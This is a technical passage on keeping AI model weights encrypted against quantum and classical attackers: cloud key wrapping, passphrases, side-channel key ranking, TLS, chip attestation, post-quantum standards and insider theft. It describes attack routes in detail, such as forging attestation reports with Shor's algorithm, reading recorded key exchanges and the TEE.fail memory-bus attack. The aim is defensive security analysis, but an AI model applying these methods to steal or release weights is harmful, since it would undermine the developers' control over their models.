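Elliptic-curve wrapping works differently but has the same weakness. The software creates a one-time key pair and combines the private key from that pair with the recipient's public key to calculate a shared secret, as in Diffie-Hellman. It derives an AES key from the secret and uses it to wrap the data key. It stores the one-time public key beside the wrapped key, because the recipient needs it to calculate the same secret. With Shor's algorithm, the thief can get the private key for either public key and then derive the AES key. This makes the design less safe against a quantum attack than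 a purely symmetric one, even though its last step is ordinary AES.

| | Data key wrapped with AES-256 | Data key wrapped with 2,048-bit RSA |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption of the weights | AES-256 | AES-256 |
| What the thief has to find | A 256-bit key | The prime factors of n |
| Quantum algorithm | Grover's | Shor's |
| Physical qubits | About 2^211, for an attack lasting 1.8 years | Under a million, by Gidney's estimate |

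A company could truthfully describe both files as "encrypted at rest with AES-256", so anyone who relies on that description also needs to know how the company wraps the data key.

### Wrapping at AWS, Google Cloud and Azure

Amazon Web Services (AWS) wraps data keys with AES when customers use the symmetric keys in its Key Management Service. According to AWS's *Cryptographic primitives*, the service's HSMs use AES-GCM with 256-bit keys for all symmetric encryption, and they derive a new AES key for each encryption from the customer's long-term key and a random 128-bit number. The service stores that number with the wrapped key. A thief who found one derived key could therefore unwrap only one data key.

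AWS KMS customers can instead choose RSA keys for encryption, and AWS describes how they can derive encryption keys through elliptic-curve key agreement. The service has added a post-quantum method, ML-DSA, but only for signatures. Knowing that a developer uses AWS KMS is therefore not enough to tell whether a copied file is safe.

Google Cloud KMS has several layers of keys. The customer's wrapping key encrypts the data key, a master key encrypts the wrapping key, and Google's internal key service protects the master key with two further layers. Google Cloud's *Cloud Key Management Service encryption*, last updated in April 2026, specifies that all the keys in this hierarchy are symmetric. Customers can also keep their wrapping key in a key manager outside Google, but then they have to check how that system protects it.

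When customers manage their own keys, Microsoft's Azure Storage encrypts the data with AES-256, then wraps the storage account's encryption key with an RSA key from the customer's vault. Microsoft lists RSA keys of 2,048, 3,072 and 4,096 bits as the supported types. An ordinary Azure Key Vault can't hold AES keys. Microsoft says its more expensive Managed HSM can, but the instructions for using it with Azure Storage also list RSA keys, in the same three sizes. A developer who chooses customer-managed keys for more control over access therefore also gets an RSA step.

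| Service and type of key | Wrapping of the data key | Effect of Shor's algorithm on a copied file and wrapped key |
|---|---|---|
| AWS KMS, symmetric key | AES-256 | None |
| AWS KMS, RSA key | RSA | Reveals the data key |
| Google Cloud KMS, standard hierarchy | Symmetric | None |
| Azure Storage, customer-managed key | RSA | Reveals the account's encryption key |

An attacker would have trouble getting the data needed for a quantum attack out of Azure. Azure Storage decrypts files before sending them to an authorised user, so someone who steals a customer's login gets readable weights and doesn't need a quantum computer. The RSA step matters if someone copies both the encrypted data and the wrapped account key from Microsoft's own systems, perhaps as an insider.

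A developer can guard against this by encrypting the weights before uploading them and wrapping the data key with AES. An attacker who gets through Azure's encryption then finds a file that is still encrypted with AES-256.

### Importing and backing up keys

A key that is wrapped only with AES in storage may have been protected by RSA on its way there. Some companies generate their own wrapping keys and import them into a cloud service, often to comply with rules about where keys must come from.

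To import a key into AWS KMS, the customer downloads an RSA public key, uses it to encrypt the key being imported, and uploads the result. An HSM then decrypts the imported key and re-encrypts it under AES. Outside China, AWS's import instructions (*Step 2*) list RSA keys of 2,048 to 4,096 bits and no post-quantum alternative. In China, an elliptic-curve method is also available for some key types. Google Cloud describes similar import methods in which a one-time AES-256 key encrypts the imported key and RSA encrypts the one-time key.

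Each AWS public key expires after 24 hours, but this only stops customers from using it for later uploads. Someone who finds the public key and the encrypted upload in an old folder or backup can still attack them decades later. If the imported key is a wrapping key, the attacker can then unwrap every data key it protects. The random numbers AWS uses to derive separate AES keys don't prevent this, because AWS stores those numbers with the wrapped keys.

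The simplest way to avoid this is to let the key service generate the wrapping key. Customers who have to import one should delete the upload files afterwards, though this won't help if somebody has already copied them.

Azure customers can import an RSA private key from a file, and Microsoft gives one command for files with a password and another for files without one. Anyone who copies a file that has no password has the private key and can unwrap the account key on an ordinary computer.

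AWS and Google Cloud don't let customers export wrapping keys in readable form. AWS transmits these keys only when customers choose to use them in several regions, in which case it copies them from one HSM to another. However, neither service can stop an intruder with valid permissions from unwrapping data keys and keeping them.

The providers also back up the keys they hold. Google Cloud takes hourly snapshots, which it keeps for four days, and copies a full backup to archival storage every day. It encrypts the key material before backing it up. Microsoft requires soft delete and purge protection on vaults used with Azure Storage, so customers can recover a key they have deleted by mistake.

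AWS keeps some HSMs offline in reserve, along with stored tokens that contain the encrypted keys its HSMs share. AWS's *Durability protection* states that this does not cover imported keys, so their owners need their own backup. A developer who encrypts that backup with RSA leaves the key open to the quantum attack that AES wrapping was meant to avoid.

The tokens themselves appear to contain a public-key step. AWS's *Keys* explains that the HSMs share 256-bit AES keys, which protect the customers' long-term keys. The HSMs use elliptic-curve Diffie-Hellman to send each other the key that encrypts those shared keys. According to AWS, a token also includes the HSMs' public keys. An attacker who had copied a token, the customers' encrypted long-term keys and a customer's disk could probably use Shor's algorithm to recover the data key. Copying the token and the long-term keys would require a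 serious break-in at AWS, because the customer's disk contains neither.

### Encrypting a file to a public key

Developers also encrypt weights with general-purpose tools, such as GnuPG and age. To encrypt a file to a recipient's public key, either tool creates a random key for the file, wraps it under the public key, and puts the wrapped key at the start of the encrypted file. GnuPG has traditionally used RSA or elliptic curves for this, and the standard public keys in age are elliptic-curve keys.

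Public-key wrapping is convenient for backups because the server that makes them needs only the public key. Someone who breaks into the server later can't use that key to decrypt old backups with an ordinary computer. But the backups are particularly exposed to Shor's algorithm, since each one carries its own wrapped key and the public key is probably in the server's configuration.

Some tools, such as the AWS Encryption SDK, a library for encrypting files before upload, let users wrap one data key with several different wrapping keys. This helps if one wrapping key is lost, but it also means that any one of them is enough to open the file. If a developer uses an AES key for daily work and adds an RSA key for emergencies, a thief can ignore the AES key and attack the RSA one.

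### Why rewrapping comes too late for stolen copies

Replacing RSA wrapping with AES takes very little work. The key service unwraps the 32-byte data key and wraps it again, and the terabyte of encrypted weights doesn't change. Microsoft explains that when customers change their key in Azure, it likewise re-encrypts only the account key.

But nothing the developer does to the original changes a copy that a thief has already made of the file and its RSA-wrapped key.

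Rewrapping may not protect future copies either. Suppose that in 2027 an attacker copies only the wrapped key, which is 256 bytes long with 2,048-bit RSA. In 2028 the developer rewraps the data key with AES. If the attacker copies the encrypted weights in 2030, the wrapped key from 2027 still opens them, because the data key is the same. To prevent this, the developer has to generate a new data key and re-encrypt the weights. Older backups of the file remain exposed until the developer deletes them.

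Routine key rotation doesn't always even rewrap the data key. In Google's Cloud Storage, a new version of a wrapping key applies only to newly created files, while existing files keep the old version. Spanner, one of Google's databases, does re-encrypt the data key under the new version.

Destroying the wrapping key is another common response to a theft. With AES wrapping, once no copy of the key exists, nobody can open the stolen file, including the owner. With RSA, a thief with a large enough quantum computer can calculate the private key from the public one, so destroying it locks out only the owner. Disabling the key in Azure has the same limitation, because it makes requests to read the data fail, but a thief with a copy of the encrypted storage doesn't need to send any requests.

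### Keys from passphrases

AES wrapping also fails if an attacker can guess the key. Hashing a weak passphrase into a 256-bit key doesn't make the passphrase harder to guess. The first step of Google Cloud's instructions allows the developer to generate the data key from a password, and a weak password undermines the rest of the procedure.

Eight random letters and digits give about 2^47.6 possibilities. An ordinary processor that tests one key every five nanoseconds would try them all in under two weeks, so the attacker doesn't need Grover's algorithm.

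A quantum computer could make a difference for somewhat stronger passphrases. Six words chosen at random from a list of 7,776 give about 2^77.5 possibilities. A million of those ordinary processors would need around 18 years on average to find the right one. Grover's algorithm takes 3.7 × 10^11 iterations to search the same possibilities. With the AES-256 circuit and error-corrected speed that Sarah D. and Peter C. assume, a single quantum computer would need about 41 years, and 1,700 of them could finish in one year. A passphrase of ten random words, about 129 bits, is roughly as hard to find as an AES-128 key.

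These times assume that turning a passphrase into a key takes no time. Good encryption software deliberately makes this step slow, for example by running a hash function a million times. That multiplies an ordinary attacker's work by a million. It lengthens a Grover search by at least the same factor, because every iteration has to run all the hashes in sequence, so the 41-year search would take at least 41 million years. A passphrase would need about 40 more bits, or three more words, to slow a quantum attacker that much.

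Few people choose the words of a passphrase at random, though, so an attacker will start by guessing song lyrics and passwords from earlier leaks. A random key held in a key service avoids this problem.

### Weak random generators

A random number generator starts from a seed, a collection of unpredictable bits, and calculates keys from it. It can't produce more different keys than there are possible seeds. Between 2006 and 2008, a faulty change to the OpenSSL library in Debian Linux left almost no unpredictable input except the process number, which had at most 32,768 possible values. The keys looked random, but an ordinary computer could try all of them quickly.

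Cloud providers seed their random number generators carefully. The generators in AWS's HSMs start with 384 unpredictable bits and add more every time the service creates key material. Google's software uses several independent sources of randomness, including the exact timing of disk operations and network packets.

This protects the wrapping key. But if the developer follows Google's advice and generates data keys locally, the quality of those keys depends on the developer's own machine. A virtual machine restored twice from the same snapshot might start with the same random number generator state and produce the same key each time.

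### Keys that have partly leaked

An attacker who records a chip's power consumption during many encryptions can score all 256 possible values of each key byte by how well they fit the measurements. Combining the scores orders the possible keys from most to least likely, and the right key's position in this list is its rank. Kotukh reports that evaluators commonly treat a rank below about 2^48 as a full break, and assume that a well-equipped attacker can search up to about 2^60 keys.

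The attacker can take the measurements with ordinary equipment and keep them for a quantum search years later. Since the attacker doesn't know the key's rank, the search goes through the list in blocks. It tests the seven most likely keys one by one, then runs Grover's algorithm on the next eight, the next 16, and so on. Kotukh shows that this takes at most about 2.69√r tests for a key of rank r. No method can use substantially fewer than √r tests, because Zalka's limit still applies to the keys within each part of the list.

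In practice, each test has to run AES and also calculate which key is at a given position in the list. Kotukh leaves open how much computation that calculation takes. The alternative is to start with larger amplitudes for more likely keys. Kotukh estimates that preparing that state takes four to five times as many T gates per iteration as testing an AES-128 key.

The limit near rank 2^58.6 for AES-128 comes from the depth of the circuit. Each test takes 2,086 layers of gates, so a machine that can run 2^40 layers has time for only about 2^29 tests. Beyond that point the attacker has to add machines, and doubling the rank doubles the number needed, as in an ordinary search. The quantum advantage, measured in gates, therefore stops growing at a factor of about 2^26. With the older circuit behind NIST's 2016 figures, it would stop growing near rank 2^46.

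The table compares Kotukh's results with the rule that quantum computers halve the number of bits of security. Each entry is the rank that an attacker without a quantum computer could search up to with the same work.

| Rank of the right key | Halving rule | Kotukh, with a depth of 2^40 |
|---|---|---|
| 2^56 | 2^28 | 2^31.4 |
| 2^80 | 2^40 | 2^54.1 |
| 2^86 | 2^43 | 2^60.1 |
| 2^128 | 2^64 | 2^102.1 |

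An ordinary attacker can already reach ranks up to about 2^60, so a quantum computer would mainly help with ranks between 2^60 and 2^86. This range is probably too wide, because Kotukh leaves out error correction. With the overhead that Jaques estimates, the quantum computer would extend the attacker's reach by a factor of roughly 50, or about six bits, instead of 2^26.

For AES-256, the advantage would stop growing at a similar point, because that point depends on circuit depth, not key length. Once leakage has reduced the rank of a 256-bit key to 2^50, the key is no safer than a 128-bit key with the same rank. But the attacker has to gather information about 32 key bytes instead of 16, so the same number of measurements would normally leave a much higher rank.

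Kotukh also simulated how quickly the rank falls. With fairly noisy measurements of an unprotected AES-128 chip, the right key typically ranked around 2^98 after 20 recorded encryptions, 2^74 after 40 and 2^32 after 80. At a depth of 2^40, a quantum computer helped about as much as recording 22 more encryptions. These numbers come from a simple model of leakage, not a real device, and some of the manuscript's circuit figures are still marked for verification. A protected chip would leak far less per measurement.

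Decrypting a one-terabyte weights file runs AES about 62 billion times under the same data key, so an attacker who can measure the processor while it loads the model can collect many measurements of that key. Such an attacker would do better to keep recording than to wait for a quantum computer. Quantum search is more useful to someone who got only a few dozen measurements before losing access to the chip.

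## Key exchange, signatures and attestation: where the exposure lies

Suppose a developer encrypts a model with AES-256, wraps the data key with AES too, and rents accelerators (chips built for AI computation) from a cloud company. A thief who copies the developer's disk can't read the weights, even with a quantum computer. But the encrypted file and its data key have to reach the rented machine, and several steps on the way rely on public-key cryptography.

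| Step | Usual public-key method | What an attacker could do with Shor's algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| The machine downloads the encrypted file | Elliptic-curve key exchange | Open a recording of the download |
| The storage server proves its identity | RSA or elliptic-curve signature | Impersonate the server |
| The rented chips report what software they run | Elliptic-curve signature | Pass off another machine as an approved one |
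| The key service sends the data key | Elliptic-curve key exchange or RSA encryption | Open a recording and read the data key |
| The processor passes the weights to the accelerator | Elliptic-curve key exchange | Open a recording of the traffic between the chips |
| The chips load their firmware | RSA or elliptic-curve signature | Install altered firmware |

### Recorded traffic

TLS 1.3, the current version of the protocol, sets up a new AES key for each connection:

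1. The client creates a one-time elliptic-curve key pair and sends the public key.
2. The server creates its own one-time pair and sends back its public key.
3. Both sides calculate the same secret from these keys with the Diffie-Hellman method.
4. Both sides hash the secret together with the messages so far to derive the AES keys.
5. The server signs the messages with the long-term key in its certificate, which proves its identity to the client.

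Both sides delete their one-time private keys afterwards, so someone who steals the server's long-term key next year can't use it to decrypt traffic recorded this year. Deleting the keys doesn't protect against Shor's algorithm, because the one-time public keys cross the network unencrypted, and an attacker who recorded them can use the algorithm to calculate a private key from either one.

Changing the AES key partway through doesn't help either. Under the TLS standard, one AES-GCM key should encrypt no more than about 390 gigabytes, so a one-terabyte file needs three keys. But each new key comes from hashing the previous secret, so an attacker who has broken the handshake can derive all three.

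If the developer encrypted the file before sending it, an attacker who decrypts the recorded transfer finds a file that is still encrypted with AES-256. They then also need a recording of the connection over which the key service sent the data key. That recording takes up a few kilobytes instead of a terabyte, so an eavesdropper could keep millions of them in the hope of getting the matching files later. The key service's connection is therefore the most important one to upgrade.

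### Attestation and the release of the data key

A developer who rents a machine normally has to trust the cloud company's administrators, who could read its memory. Confidential computing is meant to remove that need, but the developer first has to know that the machine really has the protected hardware and is running the expected software. Attestation provides the evidence:

1. A verifier, which is a program the developer trusts, sends the machine a random number.
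2. The machine's software creates a key pair. The chip writes a report containing hashes of the software it has loaded, its firmware version, the random number and a hash of the new public key.
3. The chip signs the report with a private key that is meant never to leave it.
4. The verifier checks the signature, follows a chain of certificates from the chip's key to the manufacturer's root key, and compares the hashes with a list of approved software.
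5. If everything matches, the key service encrypts the data key under the machine's new public key.

Technical documents from Intel, AMD and NVIDIA specify these signatures for three widely used systems:

| System | Signature on the report | Signatures on the manufacturer's certificates |
|---|---|---|
| Intel TDX | ECDSA with the 256-bit curve P-256 | ECDSA with P-256 |
| AMD SEV-SNP | ECDSA with the 384-bit curve P-384 | RSA with 4,096-bit keys |
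| NVIDIA Hopper accelerators | ECDSA with P-384 | ECDSA with P-384 |

Shor's algorithm breaks the signature schemes that Intel, AMD and NVIDIA use for attestation. A rented AI server typically has an Intel or AMD processor and an NVIDIA accelerator, and the verifier has to check an attestation report from each. The data key goes to software on the processor, which decrypts the weights and re-encrypts them with AES before sending them to the accelerator. A genuine report from the accelerator is therefore little protection if an attacker can forge the processor's report.

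An attacker could forge a report by taking the chip's public key from its certificate, which isn't secret, and using Shor's algorithm to find the private key. They could then sign a report that lists the approved software but contains the hash of their own public key. The verifier's random number prevents the replay of old reports, but the attacker can include it in the new one. Every check would succeed, and the key service would encrypt the data key for the attacker's machine.

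An attacker could also target one of the manufacturer's certificate keys and use it to create certificates for chips that don't exist. Revoking a single chip's certificate would not stop this.

The attacker still needs the encrypted weights, and probably a login to the key service. Some of the cloud company's staff, whom attestation is supposed to keep out, may be able to get both.

### Why recordings are the more urgent problem

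Upgrading in 2028 can't protect a key exchange that someone recorded in 2026. But a forged signature only works while a verifier still accepts that kind of signature. If the developer stops accepting attestation reports signed with ECDSA before anyone can break ECDSA, a forger can't use the old reports.

Engineers upgraded key exchange first because protecting data against future decryption is more urgent than replacing signatures. Ryan (2026) gives the same reason for why post-quantum signatures are less common in practice, in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*.

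Attestation involves both risks. The signature on the report can be upgraded later, but the encryption of the data key in the last step needs upgrading now, because an eavesdropper may be recording the encrypted key to decrypt later. A developer can often upgrade that encryption in software without changing how the chip signs its reports.

Replacing signatures still needs to start early because it takes longer. An accelerator bought today could still be running in the 2030s, and in some chips the key that checks firmware is permanently built into the hardware. The NSA warns that buying equipment without quantum-resistant protection could make "costly hardware replacement" necessary later, according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026).

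Adding a new signature method isn't enough, because an attacker can forge the old signatures for as long as verifiers accept them. Valsorda (2026) likewise argues in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* that authentication is secure only once a system no longer trusts any vulnerable root keys.

The official US deadlines also put key exchange first. According to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*, federal agencies must switch their most important systems to post-quantum key exchange by the end of 2030 and to post-quantum signatures by the end of 2031. Other systems have until 2035. Cloudflare wants to finish both by 2029. According to its post *The White House's post-quantum executive order is an important milestone*, it brought its target forward in April 2026 after new research by Google and Oratomic.

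All of these schedules assume that attackers must wait for a quantum computer. Anyone who found a practical way to break elliptic-curve cryptography on ordinary computers could forge signatures immediately.

### How ML-KEM and ML-DSA work

ML-KEM replaces the elliptic-curve key exchange. The recipient publishes a public key, the sender uses it to encrypt a random secret, and both sides derive their AES keys from that secret. ML-KEM's security comes from small errors added to a set of equations.

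A toy version with single numbers shows the idea. All arithmetic is modulo 97, so only the remainder after dividing by 97 counts. The recipient picks a public number, 40, a secret number, 3, and an error of 1, and publishes 40 along with

40 × 3 + 1 = 121, which leaves a remainder of 24.

To send one bit m, the sender picks a small number, 2, and two more errors, 1 and −1, and sends

u = 40 × 2 + 1 = 81 and v = 24 × 2 − 1 + 48m = 47 + 48m.

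The recipient calculates v − 3u, which is −2 if m is 0 and 46 if m is 1. The errors have shifted both results slightly, but the recipient can still tell the value of m because −2 is close to 0 and 46 is close to 48, which is about half of 97.

A single secret number such as 3 would be easy to guess, so ML-KEM uses between 512 and 1,024 of them, arranged in two to four groups of 256, and works modulo 3,329. It also adds small errors to its equations, because an attacker could otherwise solve them with ordinary algebra. With the errors, the attacker has to find a particular point near a target in a lattice with hundreds of dimensions, and nobody knows a practical way to do that at these sizes, even with a quantum computer.

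ML-DSA is a signature method based on similar problems. The signer picks a random mask and hashes it with the message to get a challenge. The signature combines the mask, the challenge and the secret key so that anyone can check it with the public key. If a signature would reveal something about the secret key, the signer discards it and tries again with a new mask.

Both methods need more space than elliptic curves. A public key for ML-KEM-768, the middle of three sizes, is 1,184 bytes, compared with 32 for the common curve X25519. The extra bytes make no difference when sending a terabyte of weights, but they can be a problem for hardware. For instance, AMD's SEV-SNP report reserves 512 bytes for the signature. The smallest ML-DSA signature is 2,420 bytes, so using it would require a new report format.

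### Combining them with elliptic curves

Many systems run both ML-KEM and an elliptic-curve key exchange, then derive the AES keys from the two secrets. An attacker has to break both exchanges to read the traffic. The usual combination in TLS is X25519MLKEM768.

This hybrid is useful if someone finds an attack on ML-KEM that runs on ordinary computers, because the elliptic curve would still protect the traffic until a large quantum computer exists. It is just as useful if the elliptic curve fails first. But it doesn't help against a practical quantum attack on ML-KEM, since a machine capable of it could probably break the curve too. Protecting against that attack would require a second post-quantum method based on different mathematics.

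### How far deployment has got

Cloudflare said in April 2026 that over 65% of the human traffic reaching its network used post-quantum encryption. In Mozilla's *Accelerating our post-quantum transition*, the figure for TLS handshakes started by Firefox is 52%. Mozilla says the main obstacle is web servers that don't support the new methods yet.

These figures come mostly from people browsing the web, so they are weak evidence of how companies move weights between data centres. A developer often controls both ends of such a connection, so it can refuse to connect without the hybrid exchange. A browser can't do this without cutting its users off from many websites.

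Adoption of post-quantum signatures is far behind that of post-quantum encryption. Xataka's *Casi todo Internet ya cifra para la era cuántica* describes a test of 40 well-known websites, in which 37 used post-quantum encryption and none used post-quantum signatures. Mozilla says no publicly trusted certificate authority issues post-quantum certificates yet. However, Firefox added support for post-quantum signatures in November 2026 for organisations that run their own certificate systems. A developer could use such certificates between its own servers.

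For attestation, the developer depends on chip manufacturers. The three systems described above sign their reports only with elliptic curves, and a customer can't add ML-DSA to a chip that doesn't support it. Until the developer can replace those chips, it can at least require additional checks before releasing a data key, such as a connection from a known network and a second person's approval.

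### The lattice result of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattices, reporting results that its unreleased Claude models had found. The most important result is a quantum algorithm for some of the problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Both methods use structured lattices, whose numbers follow an algebraic pattern that speeds up calculation, and the algorithm exploits that pattern.

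Anthropic had shared the papers two weeks earlier with several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of 21 independent cryptographers. According to the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the running time for a fixed number of groups is

n^O(log n),

where n is the size of each group of numbers. This grows much more slowly than an exponential. If n doubles from 1,024 to 2,048, the number of bits in the attacker's work goes up by about a fifth, whereas with an exponential attack it would double.

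But the result describes what happens as n becomes very large, and ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep n at 256, adding more groups to reach higher security levels. At the sizes in use, the new algorithm needs vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks, which are already impractical. The researchers call this amount of computation "galactic" and estimate, with help from AI models, that even 2^1000 quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions. By comparison, trying every AES-256 key takes 2^256 tests.

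The group recommends continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography, because the RSA and elliptic-curve systems it replaces would fall to a much smaller quantum computer. It also recommends:

- using the highest security level an application can support,
- combining methods based on different mathematics,
- designing systems so that operators can replace a single method quickly,
- standardising more public-key methods, even if they are less efficient.

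Ryan advises organisations that already use ML-KEM or ML-DSA to do nothing for now, because they would be more likely to lose data through a mistake in a rushed change than through this attack.

Even so, the group expects somebody to improve the attack soon, though it doesn't know whether the improvements will make the standards easier to break. Anthropic tried to extend the attack to systems in real use and failed. In a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Tech Giants Back Government Push For Quantum-Safe Security* (2026), it still rates the two standards among the strongest public-key methods available, but says the results lower its long-term confidence in structured lattices. Its other three papers raised its confidence in unstructured lattices.

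The new algorithm doesn't work against AES. It recovers an ML-KEM private key by using the structure of the public key, which is a set of equations involving the private key. AES has no public key and no underlying lattice, so an attacker with a stolen weights file has only ciphertext and some known plaintext, which the algorithm can't use. If ML-KEM failed completely, recorded connections that relied on it would be exposed, but a file whose data key had only ever been wrapped with AES would stay secure.

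### The warnings of December 2026

On 2 December, the NSA and two other US government offices said in a joint statement that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". The agencies said the discoveries don't pose an immediate and widespread threat, but didn't name the affected algorithms.

The same day, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle supported the government's guidance in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). They urged organisations to move to NIST's post-quantum algorithms "as soon as possible" and said they were working to help with the change across the internet.

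Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, distinguishes these discoveries from the lattice papers that came out two days earlier, and points out that the government's warning concerns unpublished findings. The agencies told everyone to adopt lattice-based methods faster, which they would hardly have done if they had been worried about lattices.

Valsorda quotes a list of methods to look for from NSA's advisory to the operators of national security systems. The list includes EdDSA and every elliptic curve except P-384 and P-521, but not RSA. NSA suggests 3,072-bit RSA or P-384 as a temporary measure for systems that can't move to post-quantum signatures yet. It also allows hybrid key exchange, which it had previously opposed. Valsorda infers that 256-bit curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". He thinks the attack runs on ordinary computers, because the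 agencies don't mention progress in building quantum ones.

Mozilla says it understands that there has been a substantial advance in attacking at least one widely used public-key system with ordinary computers, though nobody has told it the details. It assumes that a well-resourced government might now be able to break such a system. Soghoian reports that the security expert Bruce Schneier heard from a reliable source that P-256 was broken, in the cryptographers' sense of the word.

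A preprint from October may also be relevant. Root.cz's *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách* describes an algorithm by Akshima, Kiltz and others that attacks elliptic curves with b-bit keys on ordinary computers in time

2^O(b/(log b)^(1/4)).

Earlier general methods take about 2^(b/2) steps, or 2^128 for P-256. At b = 256, (log b)^(1/4) is below 2, so any practical gain depends on constants that the preprint doesn't give. Nobody has peer-reviewed the preprint or publicly recovered a private key with its method.

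The evidence from NSA's list is weaker than it looks. Matishak and Martin point out that NSA didn't describe the listed methods as broken, and that none of them is approved for national security systems. Xataka cites the security engineer Ryan Hurst, who recalls that NSA dropped P-256 in 2015 and that no attack on it was confirmed. According to Soghoian, the former NSA official Rob Joyce also thinks people are reading too much into the advisory. But Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, says his company received a briefing, and he advises treating both RSA and elliptic curves as affected.

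If Valsorda is right, the difference in timing between recordings and forgeries disappears for 256-bit curves, and an attacker with enough resources could already forge Intel TDX reports, though not yet AMD's or NVIDIA's. A developer can't settle whether Valsorda is right but can prepare for the possibility, for example by running the most valuable models only on machines whose whole chain of signatures uses P-384 or large RSA keys.

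NSA's list contains no symmetric ciphers or hash functions. Valsorda also sees no sign of new concern about ML-KEM or ML-DSA. Soghoian summarises a 3 December statement in which NIST said it remained confident in its post-quantum standards and would soon publish an earlier schedule for retiring the standards vulnerable to quantum attack.

The NSA recommends isolating and monitoring systems that operators can't fix immediately, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. For a developer, that could mean keeping old machines that only support 256-bit curves on a separate network, without access to the key service.

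### Weights in use

Even perfect key exchange and attestation can't protect a model from someone who is allowed to decrypt it. RAND's 2024 study listed 38 ways to steal weights, and most of them don't require breaking any encryption.

Without confidential computing, an administrator or an intruder with the same privileges can copy the decrypted weights from memory while the model answers requests.

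Stolen credentials can be just as damaging, because the key service unwraps the data key for anyone with a valid login and logs it as an ordinary request. An insider doesn't need to steal a login. RAND therefore recommends keeping the weights on a small number of closely monitored systems, reducing the number of people with access, and running a programme to detect insider threats.

Limits on outgoing traffic help because weights files are large. At one gigabit per second, copying a terabyte takes a little over two hours, but at one megabyte per second it takes more than 11 days, which gives the developer time to notice. But the data key is only 32 bytes, so if a thief already has the encrypted file, perhaps from a poorly protected backup, no traffic limit will keep the key from getting out.

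Confidential computing would stop many of these attacks, but it has weaknesses unrelated to quantum computers. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and Synkhronix demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail. They placed a device costing less than $1,000 between a server's processor and its memory to observe the encrypted data passing through. Because the same data written to the same address always produced the same ciphertext, they recovered attestation keys from Intel machines and could forge valid attestation reports.

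The attack requires physical access to a server and control of its operating system, both of which a cloud company's staff could have. It would let them forge Intel's reports, as a quantum computer would. Replacing ECDSA with ML-DSA would not necessarily prevent the attack, because an attacker might also be able to recover the new private key if it passed through the same memory in the same way.
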